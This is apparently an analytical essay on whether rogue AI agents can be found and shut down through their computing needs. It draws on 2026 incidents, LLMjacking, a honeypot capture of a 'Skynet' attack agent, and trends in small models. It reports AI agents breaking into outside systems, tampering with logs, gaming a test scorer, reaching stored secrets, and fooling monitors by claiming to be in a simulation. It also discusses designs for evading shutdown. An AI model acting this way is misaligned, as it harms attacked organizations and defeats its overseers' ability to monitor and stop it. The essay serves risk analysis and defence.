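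It took even longer to find out how many agents had taken part. Roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, though the number was first believed to be one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages. Both counts come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack.

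At 20 agents per server, 1,200 agents would occupy 60 servers, or 480 H100s, about 0.03% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's models may well need more hardware than GLM-5.2, but ten times as much would still be about 0.3%. A program that would overwhelm any home device can therefore be a very small part of the load on a large fleet of GPUs.

Anthropic's incidents involved fewer agents and took longer to come to light. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what its models wrote and did during cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents, in which models had broken into the systems of three organizations, and announced them on July 30. In all three, the model had been told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's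 models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Anthropic staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR in August. It was in transcripts that the first search had missed. All four incidents involved single copies of a model working alone, in runs of 10 to 34 hours that had been over for months when Anthropic discovered them.

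One of Anthropic's incidents also bears on the claim that payment is the easiest part to stop. The model Claude Mythos 5 tried to find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It failed, which held it up until it found a free email service. This is a weak objection to the 2024 argument, because an agent that needs a GPU server would have fewer free alternatives than one that needs an email address.

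### Noticing, searching the records and switching off

Concentrated hardware could help defenders notice a runaway agent, reconstruct what it did, or stop it. The 2026 incidents give different answers for each.

The models' need for computing power did little to help anyone notice them. Hugging Face found out from activity on its own systems, and Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's tools raised alarms about network activity rather than GPU use, and staff misjudged how serious the alarms were. Botnets are easier to notice in one respect, because constant scanning like Mirai's is visible from outside. An agent that breaks into one company at a time produces much less traffic for outsiders to see.

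The records were much more useful. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Nobody could search a botnet this way, because its activity is spread across strangers' devices, most of which keep no lasting record.

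Such a search can still miss things, as Anthropic's first one did. A model's account of its own actions can also be misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Agents may also try to alter the records. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation at OpenAI, mentions that agents tried to tamper with logs while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored their test.

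Transcripts also exist only because the developer runs the model. If an agent ran an open-weight model on a rented server, the cloud company might have billing records and some network traffic data, but it would not normally have a transcript.

Once OpenAI had decided to switch something off, it could do so far faster than a botnet can be removed. On July 5, staff investigated an alarm about the service the agents had been using for messages. They found that someone had taken control of it, and they shut it down the same day. OpenAI also took its first steps to contain the agents on July 20, the day it connected them with Hugging Face.

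Switching off the agents depended on OpenAI deciding to do it. On June 27, OpenAI could have stopped the run but saw no need to. After the shutdown on July 5, it restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave each other messages. A developer has a reason to keep its agents running because they are doing work it wants, whereas the owner of an infected camera gains nothing from the bot and would presumably remove it if told how.

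Large models may also be harder to switch off than they seem. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their tests, and there is no sign that they used this access to avoid a shutdown. An agent trying to avoid one could use the same access to interfere with the people trying to stop it. Those people could still cut the power, but only if they knew which machines to turn off.

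How quickly a model is switched off also matters, because some of the harm happens within hours. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 computers ran it.

Faster detection seems possible. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior, and that the safeguards on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the attack on Hugging Face. The companies had switched off such safeguards to measure what the models could do. They tested these defenses on incidents they already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the defenses would work on new ones.

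All of these safeguards work because the developer can see what the model reads and writes. A cloud company that rents a server to a stranger owns the GPUs but usually sees only an account, a payment and a busy machine, so a runaway agent could look much like its other customers.

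## The view that agents can borrow the hardware they need

An agent can work without GPUs on the machine it occupies and without renting a GPU server. The program that gives a model its task and runs its commands can sit on a cheap server or a hijacked device and exchange text over the internet with a model that someone else is running. If an agent runs this way, most of the advantage in detecting it disappears, because the occupied device is hardly busier than a camera infected with Mirai and the GPUs belong to someone who expects them to be busy.

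Little data has to travel between the two machines. In the 100-round task estimated earlier, the program would send the model about 10 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 40 megabytes over several hours. Each Mirai device in the attack on OVH sent that much in about 42 seconds.

### Agents that fit in 50 kilobytes

AI safety researchers began to take this possibility more seriously in early 2026, when a program called OpenClaw became popular. OpenClaw connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts and lets it keep working in the background. Everything that makes one OpenClaw agent different from another is stored in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the software is a free download, and the model usually runs on the computers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Some researchers use the term "personality self-replicator" for an agent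 that spreads by copying its text files.

The argument starts from how easily an agent can copy itself. Suppose an owner asks her agent to set up a second copy. The agent uses her account with a hosting company to rent a small server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files over and starts the program. Models could already do each of these steps in early 2026. The copy is harmless while the owner watches it, but she may lose interest, or the copy may start running scams. It would be hard to notice because it looks like any other small web program that sends requests to an AI company.

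An agent with no owner would have to pay for its own server and model. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free, so the model is probably the larger expense. People have already tried to build agents that earn enough to cover their own costs. Many of these attempts failed, but a few seem to have made money.

Evolution is also part of the argument. An agent can edit its files before copying them, whereas people had to write Mirai's many variants. The agent's copies will therefore differ, and those that are better at spreading and staying online will become more common.

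Supporters of the argument expect these agents to cause mostly scams, spam and wasted computing power rather than a catastrophe. They compare the agents to computer viruses, which waste their victims' money and time. One supporter put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 at below 20%. Supporters were concerned that such agents could appear well before any agent could steal a frontier model's weights and run them.

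Most replies were about the model. An agent that could work for long periods needed one of the best closed models. These were expensive and came from only a few companies, which could refuse the agent's requests. One OpenClaw user added that his agent was passive and kept asking for permission. He thought even someone who deliberately set up a criminal, self-copying agent would fail, because the underlying model was not inclined to behave that way.

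Supporters largely accepted this for the first such agents. They expected the obstacle to shrink as open-weight models got better at long tasks, since anyone can retrain one to behave differently and run it without an AI company monitoring it. The OpenClaw user thought this would take only six to nine months.

An agent's files and a Mirai bot are both about 50 kilobytes, but their hardware needs differ. The bot can scan for victims and carry out orders with nothing else installed. The agent's files do nothing without a model, which another machine must have the hardware to run.

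### Malware that calls a hosted model

Criminals have used hosted models in a simpler way. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described malware that queries a language model while running. According to Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, the malware uses the replies to avoid security software and to create malicious functions as needed. Unlike Dreadnode's prototype, such malware can run on almost anything with an internet connection.

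Malware that calls a model for a piece of code is not necessarily an agent, because the model may have no part in choosing the target or deciding what to do next. Forrester considers an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed on November 13, 2025, to be much more sophisticated than what Google found, and close to agentic. Anthropic disrupted the operation, which shows that a company running a model can sometimes catch people misusing it.

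### Stolen access and open servers

Criminals often avoid paying for a hosted model by stealing access to someone else's language model, which security companies call LLMjacking. One way is to steal an API key, a kind of password that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Another is to find a privately run model server that its owner has left open to the internet without a password.

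Stolen access is valuable enough to resell. In January 2026 the security company Pillar Security identified a seller known as "Hecker", who offered access to models from more than 30 providers at far below the normal price, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Buyers could pay with cryptocurrency or PayPal. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that attackers begin trying to exploit an open server within hours after it appears in public scan results.

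The best available count of open servers covers those running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Infobae reports that SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 of them in 130 countries in early 2026. About half could take automated actions as well as write text, which makes them more useful to an agent.

It is unclear from this count how many of the servers have powerful GPUs. Ollama also runs on ordinary laptops, so many of these machines may hold only small models. If one in a thousand had eight H100s, those 175 servers could run 3,500 agents on a model the size of GLM-5.2, at 20 agents per server. If none did, an agent that needed a model of this size would have to look elsewhere.

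Some attackers have already connected their own software to other people's models. Zenity Labs, a security research group, recorded three operators doing this between March and May 2026, according to Infobae. One sent a 140,000-character message that set up an automated attack tool and aimed it at a working French auction site. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes another operator who connected a desktop program to an Ollama server and gave the model descriptions of 150 tools. On June 12, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

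The 140,000-character message is roughly 35,000 tokens. Findley's old server, which read 16 tokens per second, would have needed about 36 minutes to read it before starting to reply. An attacker with this kind of tool has little use for slow machines, however many are open.

### What Symantec's decoy received

The most detailed evidence comes from a report that the security company Symantec published on October 21, 2026. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, the decoy captured the full instructions of an agent built to find exposed AI systems and use them for attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

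The operators sent these instructions themselves because they mistook the decoy for a working model. An agent's program includes its instructions, tool descriptions and history in every request, so anyone who receives even one request can learn a lot about the agent.

Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the request described about 74 tools, including ones for finding targets across the internet, breaking into web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the model was to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding and infecting new targets and installing cryptocurrency miners on them.

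The borrowed model was supposed to do the planning. Symantec calls it "a reasoning engine", and Infosecurity Magazine explains that the tool's own modules would do the scanning, break-ins and mining on other victims' machines. Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* divides the victims into the owner of the model, who pays for the computing, and the owners of the attacked servers, who lose login details and processing power.

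A day later, the decoy received a second request from a different address. It contained a disguised script for installing software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero. Help Net Security reports that the script seems to have been meant for servers that handle video from smart cameras.

The limit of 100,000 steps helps explain why the operators wanted other people's hardware. The earlier estimate assumed that a model writes 50,000 tokens in 100 rounds, so 100,000 rounds would take 50 million. At the speed ceilings calculated earlier, a TV box with a small model would need about four and a half months to write them, and a laptop 52 days. A server with eight H100s could write them in about 10 hours with GLM-5.2. Running the commands would take extra time on any of these machines.

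It would also cost the victim money. If the program kept its history down to 50,000 tokens, it would send 5 billion tokens over the run. Even at ten cents per million tokens, that would add $500 to the victim's bill. A hobbyist would probably notice this, but a company that spends much more on AI every month might not.

The instructions are strong evidence of what the operators intended. They also included tools for finding more leaked keys and open AI services. Symantec, quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, took this as a sign of a design "meant to sustain itself". Each break-in could give the agent access to the models it needed for the next one. A botnet grows in a similar way, but this agent would collect models as well as devices.

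The evidence that the agent worked is much weaker. TechRadar points out that Symantec did not give the number of attackers or compromised victims, although the same article describes the data theft as having happened. The decoy did not run any of the attack tools. Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, writes that there is no confirmed break-in to a real target. The captured history contained three earlier attempts to find weaknesses in a legal training platform for hackers, none of which found anything useful. Some other model had presumably driven those attempts, so the agent had at least got as far as making them.

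The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but not all of them came from this agent. Help Net Security reports that most were searches for AI services or exposed configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys. The total shows that many people or programs are looking for models to use, but it is a poor guide to how many agents like this one exist.

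Other decoys have attracted heavy traffic. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them aimed at AI systems. In its final week, the decoy recorded 175 active attempts to hijack the model, less than 1% of that week's requests if traffic was steady. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by the security company GreyNoise. A session can contain several requests, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

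### Many small programs and a few large machines

Symantec's agent points toward a mixed design, in which most devices carry a small program and a few powerful machines run the model. A hijacked TV box would report what it found and receive a command in return, much as a Mirai bot does. A model would write the command instead of a person, so the operator could give each device different instructions without writing them.

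By a rough calculation, this would take only a few dozen large machines. Suppose a botnet has a million devices and the model writes 500 tokens a day for each. That is 500 million tokens a day, or about 5,800 per second. If a server with eight H100s reached only a tenth of its ceiling of 1,340 tokens per second with GLM-5.2, 43 servers would be enough, or one for roughly every 23,000 devices. Serving many devices at once would further reduce the number of servers needed.

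Most botnet work needs even less. The model could write a single set of instructions to share across all cameras of the same type, and flooding a website takes no new reasoning once the attack has started. The operator would use the model only on devices where the standard instructions had failed.

Agents could rent the large machines, access them with stolen keys or hijack them. Researchers in Toronto have built an experimental worm that uses GPUs on machines it has broken into. A search for large, unexplained clusters of GPUs would not find forty-three servers, which is far fewer than the 1,250 that METR's staff disagreed about.

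However, the mixed design gives up some of what makes a botnet hard to remove. A botnet of half a million Mirai bots can lose a thousand of them and keep running. The mixed design depends on its 43 model servers, and if they go offline, a million devices are left with only the instructions they already have. An ordinary botnet has a similar weakness in its command-and-control server, but almost any cheap computer can replace that, while replacing a model server takes scarce hardware or somebody else's account.

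### Cutting off a borrowed model

Supporters of the first view can reply that access to borrowed hardware can be revoked. A provider can cancel a stolen key, and the owner of an open server can close it. If malware carries a single key in its code, canceling that key cuts off every copy at once.

This reply is strongest when an agent needs one of the best closed models. A long list of hacking tools in a request should stand out, at least if the company running the model looks for it. Hosting companies and payment firms can also act against the agent, though an agent that uses cryptocurrency and moves between hosts would be harder for them to stop.

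Decoy servers give defenders another advantage. An agent that borrows an unknown server has to send it instructions and history, and cannot be sure who will read them. If 1% of open servers were decoys, an agent would send its plans to a security company about once per hundred servers it tried.

The reply is weaker when the agent can replace access as fast as it loses it. The number of replacements it needs is:

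new servers per day = servers in use ÷ average days before the agent loses one

An agent that uses 10 servers and keeps each for a week needs about 1.4 new ones a day. If all 175,000 open Ollama servers were good enough, it could continue for more than 300 years, even if no new ones appeared. If only 175 were good enough, it would run out in about four months, or in less than three weeks if owners closed each server within a day. Several agents competing for the same servers would run out sooner. Closing servers one at a time can therefore work only if capable ones are rare and their owners act quickly.

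Defenders may need more than a week to detect an intruder. OpenAI took seven to nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had their transcripts. The owner of an open Ollama server may keep no record of requests and is not billed per token, so the main sign of an intruder would be a slower machine or a higher electricity bill. If an agent uses a stolen key, its requests appear to come from a paying customer in good standing, and the provider would have to examine their content or notice a sudden change in use.

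Canceling access also leaves the agent's program in place. The program can try another key or another provider's model, since many AI services accept requests in the same format. To remove the agent permanently, someone still has to find the cheap server or hijacked device it runs on, and that machine has no GPUs that would help identify it.

An agent is hardest to control when it runs an open-weight model on hardware whose owner is not paying attention. There may be no API key to cancel, in which case only the machine's owner or its internet or hosting provider could cut the agent off. An agent limited to open-weight models would be less capable than one using the best closed models, but it could be good enough for the crimes that botnets already commit.

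## The view that small models will remove the advantage

If a capable enough model fit on an ordinary home computer, an agent would not need a GPU server or borrowed access to a model. Supporters of this view expect this to happen because developers keep making smaller models that match older large ones. People looking for runaway agents would then have to search hundreds of millions of laptops and gaming PCs, most of them in private homes.

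### Puri's argument and Amodei's warning

Prateek Puri, of the US research organization RAND, has made the most detailed case for this view. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that governments mostly try to limit the dangers of AI by controlling large amounts of computing power, and that this approach misses small models. US export controls apply to the most powerful chips, and the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations. The models Puri studied have fewer than 30 billion parameters, fall below the European threshold, and run on chips outside the export controls. Puri is mainly concerned about criminals and propagandists rather than runaway agents, but these controls would also miss an agent on the same hardware.

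In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was extrapolating from the attack on Hugging Face, and imagined agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable.

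Amodei's warning does not depend on small models, and it does not specify what hardware the swarm would run on. A post by Anthropic's researchers made the link to home devices a month later, and Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* describes that post as fleshing out his warning. Amodei's warning therefore supports the claim that AI botnets may come soon, but only indirectly supports the claim that they will run on consumer hardware.

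### How quickly models are getting smaller

Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each model's score is its average on six tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, the size that a quarter of them did not exceed. For a score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in one year.

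The best model on the leaderboard scored 52%, so 35% is a modest level. The required size also fell for scores up to 50%, but the tenfold figure applies only to the 35% level, and the size needed for the best abilities may fall more slowly. The figure may also be out of date. The paper is from January 2026, but most of its web references were accessed in May 2025, so the year it covers may have ended that spring.

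Meta's Llama models show the same trend. Newer versions scored higher than older ones of similar size, and the gap between large and small versions narrowed, with both scoring about 45%. Puri acknowledges that a high score does not prove a model is useful, because developers may have tuned it for these tests.

### What small models could do on one chip

Puri then estimated how much hardware four kinds of harmful campaign would need if small models did the work. In one text campaign, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages on Brexit in two weeks. A second text campaign imitated a 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti, with ten emails to each of roughly 1,000 employees. The other two used fake nude images and cloned voices. Puri measured the memory traffic and arithmetic for each piece of text, image and audio on a V100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU. Puri ran a simulation that varied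 uncertain quantities, such as message length, and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions.

A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip covered a large part of the range of estimates for every campaign. Ten V100s exceeded the highest estimates, and Puri found that the ten would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

The text campaigns need even less computing than this suggests. At 75 tokens per message, 65,000 messages come to 4.9 million tokens, or about 4 tokens per second over two weeks. That is the maximum speed calculated earlier for a 3-billion-parameter model on a cheap TV box. The emails, at 300 tokens each, would take about 2.5 tokens per second. A laptop could run either campaign if a 3-billion-parameter model writes well enough. Puri cites a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political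 topics than a human control group.

Puri also argues that governments could not solve the problem by lowering their limits on computing power, because ordinary work in business and science takes more of it than any of these campaigns. This seems right for the heaviest work. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, so the Brexit campaign would take about 68,000 trillion operations. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 100,000 to 1 million trillion, but that a day of transcribing calls at a 20-person call center takes only 10 to 100 trillion, far less than the Brexit campaign. Even so, a government could tell little about who was behind a campaign from the amount of computing it used, since a research laboratory could use more in a single experiment.

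These campaigns are a weak guide to what an agent could do. The messages are independent, so a bad one doesn't affect the others. An agent breaking into a device has to get a long series of steps right, and a mistake in one can make the rest fail.

### How quantization works

Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The software takes a group of weights, finds the one furthest from zero, and divides it by 7 to get a scale for the group. It then divides each weight by the scale and stores the nearest whole number. To run the model, it multiplies the stored numbers by the scale.

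In the six weights below, the largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.56 | −5.6 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

No weight can be off by more than half the scale, which is 0.05 here. The model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the results. If all six incoming numbers were 1, the total would be 0.30 instead of 0.38. A real model adds thousands of products at a time, and many of the positive and negative errors cancel.

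A single large weight makes the rounding much less accurate. If the first weight were 2.80, the scale would be 0.40, so −0.23 and −0.56 would both round to −0.40, and 0.12 and 0.04 would both round to zero. This is why the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 described earlier has a separate scale for every 16 weights, even though the extra scales take up memory.

A small error can change the model's output when its top two choices for the next token have similar probabilities. If they are at 41% and 40%, the error can reverse their order, but at 95% and 2% it changes nothing. In conversation the second choice might be an equally good word, but in an agent's command it might be the wrong file name.

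Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model four times smaller, but developers cannot keep repeating this. With 2 bits, the same scheme would allow only the values −1, 0 and 1, and four of the six weights above would become zero. Even at 1 bit per parameter, GLM-5.2 would take up 93 GB, almost three times the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. Matching GLM-5.2's abilities on such a card therefore requires a model with far fewer parameters.

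### How distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose an agent's command has failed because a file was missing, and the model has to choose how its next command begins. The table shows how training might change the student's probabilities.

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
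| "list" (see which files exist) | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| "retry" (run the same command) | 8% | 40% | 12% |
| "stop" (give up) | 2% | 10% | 3% |

The training program measures how far the student is from the teacher:

mismatch = sum over all tokens of: teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

The mismatch is 0.37 before training and 0.01 after. The program repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the mismatch over a great many examples. Ordinary training on text would show the student only that "list" came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "retry" is a more reasonable mistake than "stop", so the student learns more from each example.

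Companies that run closed models do not usually release full probabilities, so other developers train students on the text the teacher writes. To train an agent, a developer can have the teacher carry out thousands of tasks, keep the records of the successful ones, and train the student to continue each record as the teacher did.

A narrow skill probably takes less room in a model's weights than broad knowledge. Facts are largely independent of one another, so a model has to store most of them separately, while a single procedure, such as reading an error message, checking what is missing and trying again, works for many different errors. A student model trained for one kind of task can also leave out the teacher model's unrelated knowledge, and an agent can look up some missing facts while it works.

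Scores published by Epoch AI for two models of the same size give a rough idea of what distillation can achieve. One is Qwen2.5 32B, a Chinese open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, and the other is a model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and Qwen2.5 scored 47%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, the difference was only 4 points, 74% to 70%. This is what one would expect if reasoning is easier to pass on than knowledge.

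However, the evidence is mixed. Among models with about 14 billion parameters, the distilled one led by 10 points on MMLU-Pro. The distilled models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which probably accounts for part of the gain in both tests.

In May 2025 a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, almost matching DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model from January.

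If the long reasoning made an agent write five times as many tokens, the task estimated earlier would require 250,000 tokens instead of 50,000. A TV box would need at least 17 hours to write them, instead of 3.3 hours.

### How small errors add up

Neither GPQA Diamond nor MMLU-Pro shows how a small model copes with a long task, because each question stands alone. If an agent has to get every step right, and each step is equally hard, then:

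chance of finishing = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

| Success rate per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |

A difference of one or two points could be mistaken for noise on a benchmark, but over 100 steps it can determine whether an agent usually succeeds or usually fails. Quantization can cause such a difference by changing close decisions. Distillation has a related weakness. The student model learns from records in which the teacher mostly did well, so a mistake may put it in a situation those records hardly cover, where a second mistake is more likely.

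This is the strongest reason to doubt that small models will soon be good agents, and Anthropic's results fit it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual tasks involved in copying themselves but struggled to complete the whole process reliably.

The formula underestimates an agent's chance of success because agents can recover from many errors. A failed command usually produces an error message, and the agent can then try something else. An attacker can also accept a high failure rate. With a 13% chance of success per attempt, an agent needs seven or eight attempts on average. At 3.3 hours of writing per attempt, this takes the TV box about 25 hours, which costs the attacker nothing if the device is hijacked.

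Repeated attempts help only if the failures are partly random. A model that does not understand a certain type of router will probably fail on it every time, even if a thousand copies of the model try.

### How far consumer-sized models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the lag by choosing a benchmark score and counting the months between when a leading closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model did. In an example from *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek R1 reached one such score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

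The latest estimate for models that fit on one consumer GPU seems to be from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with about 31 billion parameters scored 53.

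In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. These estimates are of little use for judging home computers, because many of the best open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, need a server.

The estimated lag of 6 to 12 months could be too short or too long. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. A model with 32 billion parameters also takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on an RTX 5090 only after quantization, and scores from an unquantized copy would be slightly too high. But *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often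 had a lucky result. If testers run more closed models, closed models will get more of these lucky results, and the lag will look longer than it is. The estimate is also more than a year old, so the lag may have changed.

Amodei expected a swarm that could take over the internet to be possible between March and September 2027. If the lag still holds, and is the same for hacking as for science questions, models of that ability would fit on a top gaming card between September 2027 and September 2028.

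### From a gaming PC to a TV box

A model that fits on an RTX 5090 is still far too large for a TV box or the weaker devices in many botnets, so the defenders' advantage might last longer than the lag for gaming cards.

The table gives rough estimates of how many years after GLM-5.2 a model of equal ability would fit on each device. The estimates assume that the required size falls tenfold each year, following Puri's trend, or threefold, an arbitrary slower rate. With three-quarters of its 32 GB free for weights, an RTX 5090 can hold a 4-bit model with about 48 billion parameters, roughly a sixteenth the size of GLM-5.2.

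| Device | Largest model at 4 bits | Reduction from GLM-5.2 | At tenfold per year | At threefold per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming card (32 GB) | 48 billion parameters | 16 times | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Phone or laptop (8 GB) | 8 billion | 93 times | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| TV box (4 GB) | 4 billion | 186 times | 2.3 years | 4.8 years |
| TV box (1 GB) | 1 billion | 744 times | 2.9 years | 6.0 years |

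The first row is close to a forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) by Ahmad Osman of the company Osmantic, who expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model in the class of GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. The lower rows are much less certain, because they extend a trend of about one year over several more years, and models below a certain size may be unable to hold the necessary skills.

The model size needed for a single skill could fall faster than the size needed for general ability. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) project that by the end of 2026, models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 at copying themselves.

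Some cybersecurity experts reject the whole scenario, arguing that the models' size would slow their spread and that they would lack the computing power to work on their own, according to Global News. The argument about size is right for large models. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would take more than eight hours to download, but a model with 27 billion parameters would take 18 minutes, and one with 4 billion less than 3 minutes. The argument about computing power is stronger because, by the earlier estimates, a TV box would need hours for a task that a GPU server could finish in minutes.

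Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis, and he saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He thought there might be no single place to shut down a worm that could improvise and run on many devices without a central service.

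### Whether attackers need to keep up with the frontier

The lag would protect defenders permanently only if attackers always needed the best models. Supporters of the third view reply that attackers need only enough skill for the task. If the skill needed to hijack a router stays the same, small models will reach it some months after frontier models do, even if frontier models have improved further by then. Defenders who see a frontier model do something dangerous in a test would then have perhaps 6 to 12 months' warning before a model on a gaming PC could do it too.

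The skill needed to break in may rise as defenders use frontier models to find and fix security flaws. If defenses improve as fast as small models do, the small models will never catch up. Puri doubts that defenders can rely on this, because many organizations lack the money and staff to put these defenses in place.

The skill an attacker needs also depends on the target. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the AI policy research organization GovAI, identifies developing elite exploits (methods of using security flaws to break in) as the main technical obstacle to worms that damage data. Its examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that relied on exploits the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits that April, and both attacks took place within two months.

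A small model is unlikely to develop exploits as good as those used in WannaCry and NotPetya, so well-maintained computers may stay out of its reach. But the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya did not have to develop those exploits either. Once a person or a frontier model has found a flaw and the method becomes public, a much weaker model may be able to follow it.

Hijacking cheap appliances takes far less skill; Mirai did it by guessing passwords. Many of these devices will never get an update, so better defenses elsewhere do not protect them. The skill needed to hijack them may stay about the same until their owners throw them away.

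TV boxes are easy for attackers to break into but can hold only the smallest models. Gaming PCs can hold much better ones, but they usually have an operating system that updates itself and an owner who would notice if games began to stutter.

An attacker could get around the mismatch with the mixed design described earlier, using gaming PCs instead of GPU servers to run the model. Suppose a gaming PC running a 27-billion-parameter model reached a tenth of its maximum of 74 tokens per second. If each TV box needed 500 tokens a day, the PC could direct about 1,280 of them, so a botnet of a million would need about 800 gaming PCs. These would be less capable than the 43 servers running GLM-5.2, but anyone trying to find them would have to search tens of millions of homes.

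## Experiments in which models copied themselves between machines

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 open-weight models could replicate themselves, meaning set up a working copy on another machine. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original, had the same functions and answered requests. *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. It has 20 groups of tasks but no test of the whole process. The best of seven frontier models scored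 above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, but the measure gives a model ten attempts and requires only one to succeed, so a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts can reach that mark.

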